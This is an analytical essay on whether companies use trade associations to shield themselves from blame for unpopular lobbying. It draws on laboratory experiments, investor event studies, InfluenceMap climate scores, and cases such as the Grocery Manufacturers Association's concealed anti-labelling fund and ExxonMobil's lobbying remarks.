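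Bartling and Fischbacher propose a rule that explains the punishments better than theories based only on outcomes or intentions. Each player is responsible in proportion to how much their move raised the probability of the unfair result. In the main version, the probability of the unfair division was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, the rate at which delegates chose unfairly, and the delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. By this rule, the delegate deserves nearly all the punishment. Receivers gave dictators about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment, which is more than the rule implies. Strictly, though, the rule depends on what receivers believed about the other players, which may have differed from what those players did.

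If outsiders judge associations this way, they should put little blame on a member whose association would have opposed the law anyway, and a lot on one that swung a divided committee. But the two members look the same from outside, so outsiders would have to find out what happened in the committee.

A delegate in this game could choose freely and received more money for choosing unfairly. An association that depends on its members' dues has less freedom, so experiments with weaker intermediaries may be a better comparison. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman 2011) describes a game in which a dictator could withhold money directly from a poorer recipient, or take it from an intermediary who would otherwise have had to share it with the recipient. A fourth player watched everything and could punish only the dictator. This player punished the dictator less when the money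 came from the intermediary, even if the intermediary was passive and the recipient ended up with less. Coffman also found that people reward charitable acts less when they are done through an intermediary, which fits the idea that companies prefer to announce popular positions themselves.

Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave the intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who acted selfishly through this powerless intermediary were punished less and made more money than those who acted directly. Observers punished the intermediary more than when the dictator made the choice, even though the intermediary could not make the result fair. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two outcomes. Appearing to have chosen therefore seems to be enough to attract blame, and an association that issues a position under its own name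 appears to have chosen it, whoever really decided.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents*, a 2020 paper on deciders and implementers, reports that people assign less responsibility to someone who has another person carry out a harmful intention than to someone who carries it out directly. That finding comes from *Dirty work, clean hands*, by Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009). In that study, some participants judged only a case of direct harm or only a case of indirect harm, while others saw both side by side. Participants judged indirect harm more mildly under conditions that favour a quick, intuitive reaction, but not under those that encourage people to reflect and compare.

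Letting people compare the direct and indirect versions of the same harm is a more useful kind of transparency than revealing that a company delegated. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, everybody knew who had delegated, and it made little difference. Comparing the two versions did make a difference. An investigator, or a reader who sees a company's own statement printed next to its association's letter, is closer to making that comparison than a customer who glances at a headline about the association. It is uncertain whether newspaper readers would reflect the way participants did.

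The laboratory results suggest that an association protects its members in two ways. Outsiders can't see which members wanted the position, and they may judge those members more gently even if they find out. The airline survey can't separate these effects, because it never told respondents that an airline had used the association to get what it wanted. The laboratory results may not apply to companies, because the players were individuals dividing small sums, and people may be less forgiving of a large company that hires professionals to argue for it.

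### How investors reacted to two leaks

Investors have a different interest from customers. They may dislike a company's politics and still be pleased if it pays. Two studies measured their reaction with a method called an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with where the price would have been without it. Researchers estimate the second part from how the share usually moves with the market:

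abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Suppose a share normally moves in line with the market. If the market rises by 0.5% on the day of a leak and the share falls by 0.3%, the abnormal return is −0.8%. Researchers add up these daily figures over a short period around the leak and average them across the companies. Because all the companies in a leak have the same event date, other news that affects many of them that week can distort the average.

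An event study's result also depends on the length of the period it covers and the companies it includes. *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity* (Werner, 2017) describes four earlier event studies of *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on independent political campaigning. Two found no general effect on politically active companies and two found positive effects, apparently because they differed in these ways. All four measured what investors expected companies to do with the new freedom, and none looked at companies known to have used it.

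Werner was able to do that because the names of donors to a non-profit controlled by the Republican Governors Association came out by accident. The non-profit did not have to disclose its donors, but in September 2014 *The New York Times* published the names of 91 companies that had given it money. Sixty-six of them were publicly traded. On average their abnormal returns were positive, and they were higher for companies in heavily regulated industries and for those that had already donated to candidates. They were negative for companies whose shareholders had recently proposed a resolution asking the company to disclose its political spending.

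Leiponen notes in a summary of the study that this is puzzling at first. If secrecy made the donations valuable, losing it should have hurt the company. The likely explanation is that investors learned the company had access to governors and their senior staff. Such access would be worth most to a company whose profits depend on state regulators.

In *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity*, Minefee, McDonnell and Werner (2021) applied the same research design to a different leak and got the opposite result. In 2011 a whistleblower revealed the corporate sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and state legislators together and drafts model bills for the legislators to introduce. According to Blumberg, more than 59% of the 169 publicly traded sponsors in the study had negative returns after the disclosure, and average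 losses ranged from 0.06% to 2.66% depending on the period measured.

For a company worth $50 billion, that is between $30 million and $1.3 billion. The lower figure is well within an ordinary day's movement, and a share price can recover from even the upper one in a few weeks. The 59% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because about half of any group of companies will have negative abnormal returns over a given period without a leak.

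Werner attributes the difference to the two groups' reputations. Investors saw giving to the governors' group as a legitimate investment, and the group was not involved in a controversy at the time. ALEC, however, was accused by critics of abusing its charitable status, and it had taken controversial positions on voter registration and "stand your ground" gun laws. Probably few of its sponsors had a business interest in those gun laws, so investors saw little benefit to offset the bad publicity.

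This seems convincing, but two leaks are too few to rule out the effect of other differences between them, such as the mix of companies or the three years that separated them. In both studies, though, companies did worse if their shareholders had already asked them to disclose political spending. In October 2015 the heads of the Business Roundtable, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to their members encouraging them to resist pressure for voluntary disclosure. A company that followed this advice could fare worse in a later leak.

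Neither group is a trade association, which limits what we can learn from the studies about shielding. One was a campaign-spending arm of a political party's governors, and the other counts state legislators as its members. In both cases, the company's donations were themselves secret. Investors usually know, or could easily guess, that a carmaker belongs to the carmakers' association, so learning that it is a member tells them little. An association also mostly lobbies for policies that would raise its members' profits. Investors who discovered that a company had quietly pushed its association to oppose a costly law might well approve.

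The ALEC case is closer to one where an association takes up a cause unrelated to its members' business, and a company can then suffer for a position it never needed. But a company has less reason to hide ordinary lobbying against a costly regulation from its investors than from its customers, unless the investors expect the customers to find out.

### Employees

Employees might be harder to appease than customers because they know more about their company, and some can easily leave for a competitor. Minefee and colleagues found that ALEC sponsors with liberal-leaning employees had more negative stock returns. Amazon, General Mills, Consolidated Edison and Amgen were among the companies whose sponsorship clashed with the views of most of their staff. Companies with a strong record of corporate social responsibility saw a milder reaction, perhaps because investors gave them the benefit of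 the doubt.

This is evidence about how investors expected employees to react. Investors probably thought that staff would be upset and that the company would find it harder to keep and recruit people, but a share price can't show whether anyone resigned, or whether employees would be more forgiving if the company had worked through a trade association. The theory gives some reason to think they would be, since an engineer who is unhappy about an association's lobbying will often find that competing employers belong to it too. The company would lose that protection if one competitor left the association or publicly disagreed with it, much as the brown airline lost its protection once the green one spoke.

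## Do companies' public positions show the pattern?

Toenshoff's theory predicts that consumer-facing companies in particular will take more popular positions than their associations, and will stay silent when an association takes an unpopular one. She tested this on climate policy, using scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates the climate lobbying of large companies and their associations.

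### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

InfluenceMap's analysts collect public evidence of what an organisation wants from climate policy, including consultation responses, executives' speeches, websites, social media posts, press reports and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They score each piece from −2, for clear opposition, to +2, for strong support. Supporting a proposal with conditions that would weaken it earns −1. According to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology*, analysts usually judge comments on a specific government proposal against the proposal itself. They judge more general statements against the findings of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

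The analysts sort the evidence by topic and type of source, then combine it into an overall score from 0 to 100. Consultation responses and statements from top management count most. Scores above 75 indicate broad support for policies that would meet the Paris Agreement's goals, and scores below 50 indicate growing opposition. In February 2025 companies' own scores ranged from 15, for the Australian energy provider Sunset Power International, to 89, for Adobe.

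Associations get an overall score in the same way. Each company then gets a separate association score, which is a weighted average of its associations' scores. An association gets more weight if it is powerful or close to the company, for instance if the company has a seat on its board, and less if the company has openly disagreed with its climate position. Openly disagreeing with a hostile association therefore improves a company's association score and makes its member-association gap look smaller.

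Silence does not lower a company's score, because when analysts find no evidence in a category, they shift its weight to the evidence they do have, according to InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions*. This is fair to a supermarket with no position on power stations, but it also rewards a company for not disclosing its least popular positions.

The invented scores below show how a gap can arise. For simplicity, all topics count equally, an average of −2 becomes 0 and an average of +2 becomes 100.

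| | Carbon tax | Emissions limits | Renewable energy | Energy efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | **50** |
| Outspoken company | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | **75** |
| Quiet company | silent | silent | +1 | +1 | **75** |
| Openly opposed company | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | **50** |

The outspoken company and the quiet company both score 25 points higher than their association, but only the outspoken one contradicts it. The quiet company may privately want the same things as the openly opposed company, in which case its silence on two topics raised its score from 50 to 75. It may instead have no view on those topics, and it would still score 75.

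### A wider gap at companies with retail customers

Toenshoff's data cover more than 450 large companies. She counted a company as consumer-facing if it earned at least a quarter of its revenue from products sold to retail customers, those customers could tell who made the products, and it had no near-monopoly. About 38% qualified, including Apple and Mercedes. The business software company SAP and makers of car parts did not.

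She then subtracted each company's association score from its own. The gap was about 7 points wider for consumer-facing companies. That is roughly half the lobbying scores' standard deviation of about 13 points, and a little more than one of InfluenceMap's 5-point letter grades. When Toenshoff compared companies only with others in the same sector, the gap was about 5 points wider.

Her supplement repeats the analysis with different choices about whom to include and how to classify them:

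| Version of the analysis | Extra gap at consumer-facing companies | Extra gap within sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | about 7 | about 5 |
| Borderline companies counted as half consumer-facing | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Only companies that lobby relatively actively | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Without the financial sector | 7.9 | 5.0 |

The borderline companies include oil companies that earn a small part of their income at petrol stations. In the version that counts them as half consumer-facing, companies with no retail exposure scored on average less than 1 point above their associations. Most large companies outside consumer markets therefore had scores close to those of their associations.

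Individual companies vary a lot around these averages. Apple scored 86 and its associations 64, but IKEA, which also depends on shoppers, scored 80 and its associations 75. Alstom, which makes trains and has no retail customers, scored 19 points higher than its associations. The size of a company's gap is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it sells to the public.

### Contradiction and silence

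To find out where the gaps came from, Toenshoff compared each company with the average of its associations on 11 climate topics. When both had taken a position, consumer-facing companies were greener than their associations in 72% of cases and other companies in 63%. If companies and associations did not differ systematically, both figures would be about half, or slightly less because Toenshoff counted ties as "not greener".

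Companies without retail customers were greener than their associations in 63% of cases, yet their overall scores were barely higher. This is possible because the 63% doesn't reflect the size of each difference, and the overall scores give some topics and associations more weight. A company can be slightly greener than its associations on most topics and much less green on an important one.

Silence was less common than disagreement. Toenshoff's supplement includes 4,338 cases in which at least one of a company's associations had taken a position on a topic. The company had also taken a position in 3,610 of them, so it was silent in about one case in six. Companies rarely spoke when all their associations were silent. This happened in 1.7% of cases, too few for Toenshoff to analyse.

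How often companies stayed silent depended on what their associations were saying:

| Associations' average position | Consumer-facing companies silent | Other companies silent |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly unfriendly to climate policy (−1.5) | 33.5% | 26% |
| Neutral (0) | 19% | 18% |
| Strongly friendly (+1.5) | 4% | 10.5% |

Silence is 29.5 percentage points higher at consumer-facing companies when their associations take the unfriendly position than when they take the friendly one, compared with 15.5 points higher at other companies. This 14-point difference is the study's best evidence that consumer-facing companies choose when to speak. The two groups are about equally silent when their associations are neutral. If consumer-facing companies simply had less to say about climate policy, they would be quieter then too.

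The percentages are not direct counts, however. Toenshoff fitted a straight line to each group, and the table gives points on these lines:

consumer-facing companies: % silent = 18.8 − 9.8 × associations' position

other companies: % silent = 18.3 − 5.1 × associations' position

The difference between the slopes is statistically significant but imprecise. The estimate is 14 points, and the standard error in the supplement implies a plausible range of about 1 to 27. Adjusting for region and sector raises the estimate to 16.

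Nearly half of the 14 points also reflects companies speaking up for something popular, which Toenshoff's theory predicts too but which is not shielding. Consumer-facing companies were 7.5 points more likely than others to be silent when their association was unfriendly, and 6.5 points less likely when it was friendly. This near-even split results from the lines being straight and almost meeting at the neutral position, so the real behaviour could be mostly credit-seeking or mostly blame avoidance.

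### What one silent company tells an investigator

Toenshoff's estimates imply that if an association strongly opposed a climate law in 1,000 cases, a member that is a well-known consumer brand would stay silent in 335 of them, and a member without retail customers in 260. If those 260 show how often companies stay silent for reasons unrelated to customers, only 75 of the brand's 335 silences, or 22%, need further explanation.

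The share could be higher, since companies without retail customers may also be hiding, for example from investors or employees. If all silence above the neutral rate counts as shielding, about 188 of the 335 silences are ordinary and the other 147, or 44%, are shielding. That count includes any extra silence with other causes, yet a silent consumer brand is still more likely than not to have an ordinary reason.

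A company's silence is therefore weak evidence unless, as with Volkswagen in 2020, there are other signs that it chose to keep quiet.

### What else could produce these numbers

Toenshoff says her results cannot be interpreted causally. Consumer-facing companies differ from others in many ways besides their fear of boycotts, and the most important may be that climate laws often cost them less. A chocolate maker, for example, loses little from a carbon tax, so if it belongs to a general business association alongside steelmakers, it will take greener positions than the association even if it is hiding nothing.

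Looking within sectors answers part of this objection, because it compares car brands with makers of car parts instead of chocolate makers with steelmakers. But the sectors are broad. Transportation includes the airline easyJet, the shipping company Maersk and the French post office, and information technology includes both Apple and Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies. A better test would compare companies that belong to the same associations, but none of Toenshoff's published checks does that.

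The silence results are harder to explain this way. A company that honestly wants a carbon tax has good reason to say so when its association attacks one, so a preference for greener laws should make it speak up more. But differences in topic could produce the same pattern of silence. Associations may be most hostile on matters such as the future of gas, which a clothes retailer has little reason to discuss, and friendliest on renewable energy, which the retailer buys. Toenshoff's models adjust for region and sector but not for topic.

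The data also group different laws under one heading, which may exaggerate contradiction. For example, an association that opposed a carbon tax in Germany would appear to contradict a member that supported one in Canada. Toenshoff points out that the grouping probably hides some cases of silence too, since a company that commented on the Canadian tax counts as having spoken even if it avoided the German one.

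Another concern is that InfluenceMap, which did the scoring, plainly wants associations to change. In its *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025), one of its managers said that European associations "need to urgently reassess their priorities". Its method also treats a government's proposal as the standard, so a company that thinks a proposal is badly designed can look like an opponent of climate action. InfluenceMap says, however, that it takes no position on government policy and that its scores would be the same whoever did the work.

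Some evidence suggests that the scoring is hard to reproduce. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research on automated text analysis, reports that language models trained on InfluenceMap's evidence scored only between 31% and 57.3%, depending on how strictly researchers marked them. The models also had to find the relevant pages and identify the topic, so this does not show that two human analysts would disagree. Harsh scoring could explain Toenshoff's results only if it treated consumer-facing companies differently, which might happen if analysts give well-liked brands the benefit of the doubt.

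The choice of sources may matter more than who scores them. Analysts draw on companies' filings with financial regulators and their answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data for investors, but associations have no equivalent. Analysts also count company websites and social media posts, which a consumer brand has more reason than a parts maker to fill with support for climate action. The brand's gap would then widen even if it left no lobbying to its associations, which would reflect reputation management rather than shielding.

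Toenshoff defends the data by noting that several corporate lobbyists told her they knew about InfluenceMap's work. A company that worries about its reputation should therefore be especially careful with the statements InfluenceMap can see. But this awareness also makes public positions a poor guide to private ones. A company could contradict its own website in undisclosed meetings, which InfluenceMap does not cover.

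### Older surveys and newer findings

Evidence of a gap is older than Toenshoff's study. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, assessed 14 associations active on climate policy. Its 2013 report, *Assessing Trade and Business Groups' Positions on Climate Change*, warned that an association's position might represent only some of its members.

That year CDP began asking companies whether they agreed with their associations. According to UCS's *Tricks of the Trade* (2014), 15 of the companies that replied said they sat on the board of the National Association of Manufacturers, and nine of those described their climate position as "mixed" or "inconsistent" compared with the association's. Board members ought to have more influence than most members, so either a minority prevailed or some of the nine did not object strongly. We can't tell which from their answers, because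 a company that quietly backed the association would have had good reason to give the same reply.

UCS also checked the published board lists of four large associations and found that most of the listed companies that responded had not mentioned their seats. The companies may have been hiding the seats, or the staff who filled in the form may not have known about them. Many companies, especially smaller ones, indicated that they could not influence their associations' climate positions, which is an innocent reason for a company's position to differ from its association's.

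More recent figures from Europe show companies changing faster than associations. InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU’s Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) covers nearly 200 companies and 80 associations. Between 2019 and 2025, the share whose lobbying fully matched the Paris goals rose from 3% to 23% among companies and from 2% to 12% among associations.

InfluenceMap attributes the difference to a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which associations move towards the positions of the few members that fight regulation hardest. Toenshoff also expects opponents to work harder inside associations, but InfluenceMap's explanation doesn't require any company to hide its position. In 2025, 13% of the companies still publicly opposed the policies needed to meet the goals, and they could have held their associations back without secret help from the rest.

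Of the 23 major associations that InfluenceMap graded in both 2019 and 2025, 19 improved and two got worse. The European carmakers' association, which had opposed Euro 7, rose from E+ to D+. This trend counts against a simple version of shielding, in which companies become greener in public by moving their opposition into associations, because the associations should then have become more hostile. Companies may still have left their remaining objections to associations, but the total amount of opposition appears to have fallen.

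Many companies also oppose climate policies openly. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* examined companies that attended UN climate summits and found that 41% held positions that did not support energy transition policies. Fear of blame evidently did not stop them from taking these positions publicly, though many companies at these summits may have had more to lose from the policies than from bad publicity.

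An association can also overstate how many companies agree with it. In February 2026, an industry petition attacking the EU's carbon price implied that about 1,350 companies and associations supported its demands. Politico's *Big EU lobby groups exaggerated industry support for attack on carbon price* (2026) reported that some of the companies denied having signed up. If they were telling the truth, it would be wrong to treat the petition as evidence of what they privately wanted. But a company that had agreed and then regretted the publicity might have issued the same denial.

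The French oil company TotalEnergies has won praise for voluntary steps to reduce its methane emissions while backing dozens of lobby groups that fight methane rules, according to Marchand and Jordan (2026), in *French Oil Giant Backs Dozens of Lobby Groups Fighting New Methane Rules*. This contrast does not by itself show a gap between the company's position and that of its associations, because a company can cut its emissions and still object to a law that would force it to. To establish a gap, an investigator would have to compare the groups' lobbying with what TotalEnergies itself told governments about the same rules.

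All of this evidence concerns climate policy. Researchers could try the same comparison for human rights laws using Social LobbyMap, which scores companies and their associations separately (Stonestreet, *Corporate lobbying influence on human rights legislation*).

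## What do internal documents and admissions show?

Public positions can show that a company kept quiet while its association lobbied, but not why. Evidence of the reasons has to come from what insiders wrote or said expecting it to stay private. Such evidence is scarce, and much of it is ambiguous. The clearest comes from an American food association that wrote down its reasons and later had to give the documents to a state attorney general.

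### The "Defense of Brands" account

In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on packaged food containing genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) campaigned against it. According to the trial judge's findings in *State of Washington v. Grocery Manufacturers Association* (Thurston County Superior Court, 2016), opponents spent $43 million, almost $22 million of which came from GMA and its members. GMA donated less than $500,000 and lent the campaign $1.5 million, so most of the $22 million came directly from member companies, whose names were public.

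Voters rejected the proposition, but some members faced boycotts and some GMA staff received threats. In January 2013 GMA's president, Pamela Bailey, told the board that activists had attacked members for funding the winning campaign and were trying to turn shoppers against their brands.

Washington State was about to vote on a similar measure, Initiative 522. At the same board meeting, Louis Finkel, who ran GMA's government affairs, said that companies would have to contribute a lot of money to defeat it. He added that GMA had found a way to shield individual contributors from public scrutiny. According to minutes of the board's finance committee, quoted in the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Documents shed more light on efforts to shield contributors to $11M voter*, spending would appear under GMA's name, which would "provide anonymity and eliminate state filing requirements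 for contributing members".

The board approved the plan on 28 February 2013. Haspel (2016) reports in *Big Food Accused of ‘Elaborate Scheme’ to Kill GMO Labeling Effort* that companies paid into a separate "Defense of Brands" account on top of their ordinary dues, in proportion to their sales. PepsiCo gave the most, at $1.7 million, followed by Nestlé USA at $1.1 million. Haspel lists $565,000 from Coca-Cola, but the attorney general's office said the company gave more than $1 million.

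Fewer than 40 of the Grocery Manufacturers Association's (GMA) more than 300 members made the optional payments, and most of those had a seat on the board, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Washington v. Grocery Mfrs. Ass'n* (2020). GMA collected over $14 million in 2013 and passed $11 million to the "No on 522" campaign as its own contribution.

GMA also told members what to say if journalists called. If asked whether it was funding the campaign, a company was to answer "No", then say that it supported GMA and GMA's opposition to the initiative. GMA had rejected an earlier draft in which members would say the association used the funds at its own discretion. Its staff worried that this answer would lead reporters to ask about "a 'secret' fund of some kind".

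A company that followed this script would have admitted opposing the initiative but denied paying to defeat it. The food companies were mainly hiding how much they cared, which their contributions would have shown. Volkswagen, by contrast, was silent on Euro 7 in 2020, and outsiders could not tell what it wanted.

The state sued in October 2013, a few weeks before the vote. Within two days GMA agreed to register as a political committee and name its contributors. Haspel says the disclosure got little publicity. Voters narrowly rejected Initiative 522, so opposing labels was not unpopular with most of them, at least by the end of an expensive campaign. But a food company can lose more from a minority of shoppers who boycott it than it gains from a majority who do nothing, and GMA's board had just seen the harm such a minority could do.

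The contrast with California makes this unusually good evidence of motive, because the association and its position were the same in both campaigns. Companies paid in their own names in California in 2012, activists attacked them, and the next year they paid through GMA. Dictators in Bartling and Fischbacher's laboratory game similarly delegated far more often when the receivers could punish them.

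GMA also told its board that the account would help companies budget, because they would know in advance what the campaign would cost them. This was probably true, but it doesn't explain the secrecy, since GMA could have set up the same fund and published the donors' names. Bailey and Finkel testified that shielding members had not been a concern, and Finkel described it as merely an ancillary benefit, but the trial judge, Anne Hirsch, did not believe them.

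### What the courts decided

GMA's main defence was that it had spent its own money. It argued that Washington law treats a trade association spending its own funds as a single entity, so it did not have to name the companies behind it.

The state Supreme Court disagreed in 2020 because of how GMA had raised the money. Under Washington law, an association funded by dues becomes a political committee if it asks members for payments set aside for an election campaign and the members know, or should know, what the money is for. It must then register and name its contributors. The companies knew because GMA told them when it was about to transfer their contributions to No on 522.

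The court also ruled that GMA had concealed the source of the money. GMA argued that failing to file reports could not count as concealment without some separate act meant to mislead. The court found two such acts: creating the account to hide the donors, and advising members on how to divert attention from them. It accepted that associations may lawfully raise money and advise members about the press, but GMA's purpose made both acts illegal, so the court had to rule on motive.

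GMA also argued that disclosure would expose its members to reprisals. Jenkins (2018), in *Foodmakers to argue Washington's $18M fine unconstitutional*, reported that GMA claimed channelling the money through the association had shielded companies from boycotts and even death threats. GMA's executives had testified that shielding was not a concern, but its lawyers now presented it as a constitutionally protected benefit.

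The court was not persuaded. The death threats in the record were aimed at GMA or Bailey, and GMA's name was on the contributions anyway. The court also thought GMA had come up with the fear of reprisals after the fact to justify breaking the disclosure law. That doesn't contradict the evidence that members wanted to avoid criticism, because the court was considering whether they faced the kind of danger that would excuse them from disclosure. It did not think consumer boycotts and attacks on a company's Facebook page were enough.

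Bailey also testified that GMA's membership list was public, and that activists harassed smaller members that were not involved in the GMO campaign and asked them to leave the association. Some told GMA that they would have to leave. The court suggested that naming the real donors would, if anything, have protected these companies. Toenshoff's theory assumes that blame for an association's lobbying is spread across its members, and here some of the blame apparently fell on companies that had not paid for the campaign.

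The state had asked for a penalty of $14.6 million, tripled to almost $44 million because the violation was intentional. Hirsch set it at $6 million and tripled that to $18 million. An appeal court removed the tripling, ruling that it applied only if GMA had known it was breaking the law. The Supreme Court restored it in 2020, ruling that GMA only had to have intended the act the law forbids, in this case hiding the donors.

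The remaining question was whether the $18 million penalty was unconstitutionally excessive. GMA argued for no more than $622,800. In January 2022 the state Supreme Court upheld the full amount 5–4. The majority opinion in *State of Washington v. Grocery Manufacturers Association* (González, 2022) held that a court may base the penalty on the amount concealed, because the concealment "struck at the core of open and transparent elections". The association, by then renamed the Consumer Brands Association, said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the case (ClickOnDetroit, 2022).

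Justice Johnson, who agreed in 2020 that GMA had violated the law but objected to tripling its penalty, pointed out that Food Democracy Action!, which supported the initiative, had also failed to register and file reports in that election. That group received a penalty of about $319,000, which the state did not ask to triple. The difference bears on whether the state treated GMA fairly, but not on what the minutes show about GMA's motive.

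The rulings also don't affect most shielding, because they concern money that members gave for an election campaign. An association that uses ordinary dues to lobby legislators against a bill can hide its members' wishes just as well without meeting the test the courts applied to GMA.

### Health insurers and the US Chamber of Commerce

The insurers' case involves much more money than GMA's, but the evidence of motive is weaker. While Congress was debating President Obama's health reform in 2009, the insurers' association, America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), pledged general support for reform. It also gave $86.2 million to the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the bill's biggest opponents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AHIP donated $86M to lobby against health reform law*.

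ThinkAdvisor's *Insurers Raised $86 Million to Fight Public Option* (2010) reports that the money was meant to stop the "public option", a government-run insurance plan that would have competed with private insurers. The $86 million was more than AHIP's entire 2008 budget and equal to 40% of the Chamber's 2009 spending. National Journal's *AHIP Gave More Than $100 Million to Chamber’s Efforts to Derail Health* (2013) reports that AHIP gave another $16.2 million in 2010, during the final push to kill the bill, bringing the total to $102.4 million.

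While the health bills were still before Congress, two health care lobbyists told National Journal that six insurers had paid between $10 million and $20 million for advertisements attacking the bills. AHIP had collected the money and passed it to the Chamber of Commerce. KFF Health News' *Major Insurers Funded Chamber Of Commerce Ads Attacking Health Bills* lists the insurers as Aetna, Cigna, Humana, Kaiser Foundation Health Plans, UnitedHealth Group and Wellpoint.

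The full sum for 2009 emerged in November 2010, after the law had passed, when the two organisations released their annual tax records. They had to disclose the amount transferred but not the other party, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by People For the American Way. The Chamber reported $86.2 million from a single unnamed group. Bloomberg identified the group as AHIP with help from a person briefed on the transaction, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2010).

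A Chamber spokesman said the money paid for advertisements, polling and grassroots events to build opposition to the bill. In a statement published in Bloomberg's report, which National Nurses United reprinted, the Chamber said it used the funds to promote "a market-based health-care system" and reforms that would widen access to care and lower its cost.

National Journal concluded that paying through a back channel had allowed the insurers to look supportive of reform. That is plausible, but it is the reporters' inference. Unlike in the GMA case, no published minutes show an executive saying that the insurers needed to keep their names off the campaign. The insurers could also have supported reform in general and opposed the public option without contradicting themselves. They voiced some of their opposition while negotiating with the White House and the Democrats writing the bill, so they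 did not hide it completely.

AHIP may have funded the Chamber's campaign simply because the Chamber was better at this work. The Chamber could run a national campaign on behalf of business as a whole, and AHIP would have had to more than double in size to spend the same amount itself. But that doesn't explain the secrecy, since AHIP could have hired the Chamber publicly. It probably kept quiet less out of worry about customers than because the Democrats it was negotiating with would have been less willing to make concessions to an industry that was openly paying for the campaign against them.

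The case also shows why an association sometimes does little to protect its members from blame. AHIP is known as the health insurers' association, so viewers would have linked an advertisement in its name to insurers almost as easily as one the insurers ran themselves. The Chamber's members come from nearly every industry, so few viewers would have connected its advertisements with health insurers in particular.

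### An ExxonMobil lobbyist's job interview

In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior lobbyist for ExxonMobil in Washington, had a video call with people from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, who had convinced him they were recruiters seeking a lobbyist for a major client. Channel 4 News (2021) broadcast the recording on 30 June. According to McCoy, ExxonMobil was lobbying senators at the time to remove climate measures from President Biden's infrastructure bill.

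"We don't want it to be us," McCoy said of difficult conversations with politicians, especially in hearings. ExxonMobil would have its associations answer the tough questions and be "the whipping boy for some of these members of congress", according to Common Dreams's (2021) transcript. He gave the recent example of a member of Congress inviting the company's chief executive to a hearing, where McCoy expected him to be torn apart. The company's reaction was "well, why us?" (quoted in Raw Story).

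ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and apologised for them. He said they did not represent the company's position and that the lobbyists in the recordings had never been involved in developing its policies on the issues they discussed. Even if that is true, McCoy's account of the hearings could still be accurate, because a lobbyist can know whom a company sends to Congress without having written its climate policy. McCoy still worked at ExxonMobil a month after the broadcast, when the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to invite him to an interview.

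McCoy's account calls for caution because he thought he was being considered for a job, which gave him a reason to sound cunning and well connected, and because Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil, arranged the call. But he had no reason to invent this particular practice, and sending an association's president to a hearing is common enough that he seems to have regarded it as routine.

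His words only partly fit the theory. The public knows that ExxonMobil belongs to the American Petroleum Institute, so sending the institute to testify conceals little, but it spares the company a televised confrontation and the headlines that would follow. The association takes the blame by testifying, much as the powerless intermediaries did in Oexl and Grossman's experiment.

ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax in its own name. McGreal (2021) reported in *The Guardian* that McCoy called this support "an easy talking point" because no such tax was going to pass. Woods, however, said that ExxonMobil was firmly committed to carbon pricing. If McCoy was right, the company was taking credit for supporting a popular policy that it did not expect to become law. Such a statement would still count in the company's favour under InfluenceMap's method.

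NPR (2021) reported that after the broadcast Ro Khanna, chair of a House environment subcommittee, said he would ask the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and other fossil fuel companies to testify and would subpoena them if they refused. Woods and three other oil executives testified that October. Two association presidents did so too, this time alongside the companies rather than in their place.

### The congressional report on "doublespeak"

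The investigation that led to that hearing ended with a report on 30 April 2024. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee and the Senate Budget Committee wrote it from more than 4,500 previously undisclosed documents that the industry had handed over under subpoena. The Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health's *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* lists the targets as ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce.

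In a report on Big Oil, congressional Democrats argue that the industry has moved from denying climate change to what they call deception, disinformation and doublespeak. They allege that companies lobbied against climate rules that those companies supported in public (Li, *Congressional report reveals how big oil engaged in disinformation*, 2024). They also argue that the industry has relied on trade organisations (Axios, *Democrats unveil Big Oil report after 3-year investigation*, 2024).

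Most of the findings that made the news were about the companies' own public claims. The companies had promoted natural gas as a climate-friendly fuel while acknowledging internally significant evidence that its total emissions were as bad as coal's. They had also privately conceded that their public promises to cut emissions were incompatible with their business plans, as The Hill's *Senate, House Dems* reported. DeSmog adds that they knew technologies such as algae-based biofuels were less green and less feasible than they claimed.

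These serious accusations are mostly about companies contradicting themselves in their own names. To show shielding, a document would have to link the use of an association to a wish to protect the company's name, as GMA's minutes did. Without that link, an oil company may have relied on the American Petroleum Institute for the usual reasons companies belong to associations.

ExxonMobil replied that these were old allegations it had already answered in Congress and in court. The American Petroleum Institute dismissed the report as a political exercise that distracted from inflation and the country's need for energy. Both said little about the individual documents. The industry has a point about politics, though, because only one party's staff wrote the report and they chose which passages to quote. The committees published the documents alongside the report, so others can check those choices.

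### What people in associations say

Interviews can reach people who have never been sued or secretly recorded. The association representative who called member companies "terrified" was talking to Toenshoff about an ordinary part of the job. Other lobbyists and corporate representatives also told her they were very worried about a public backlash.

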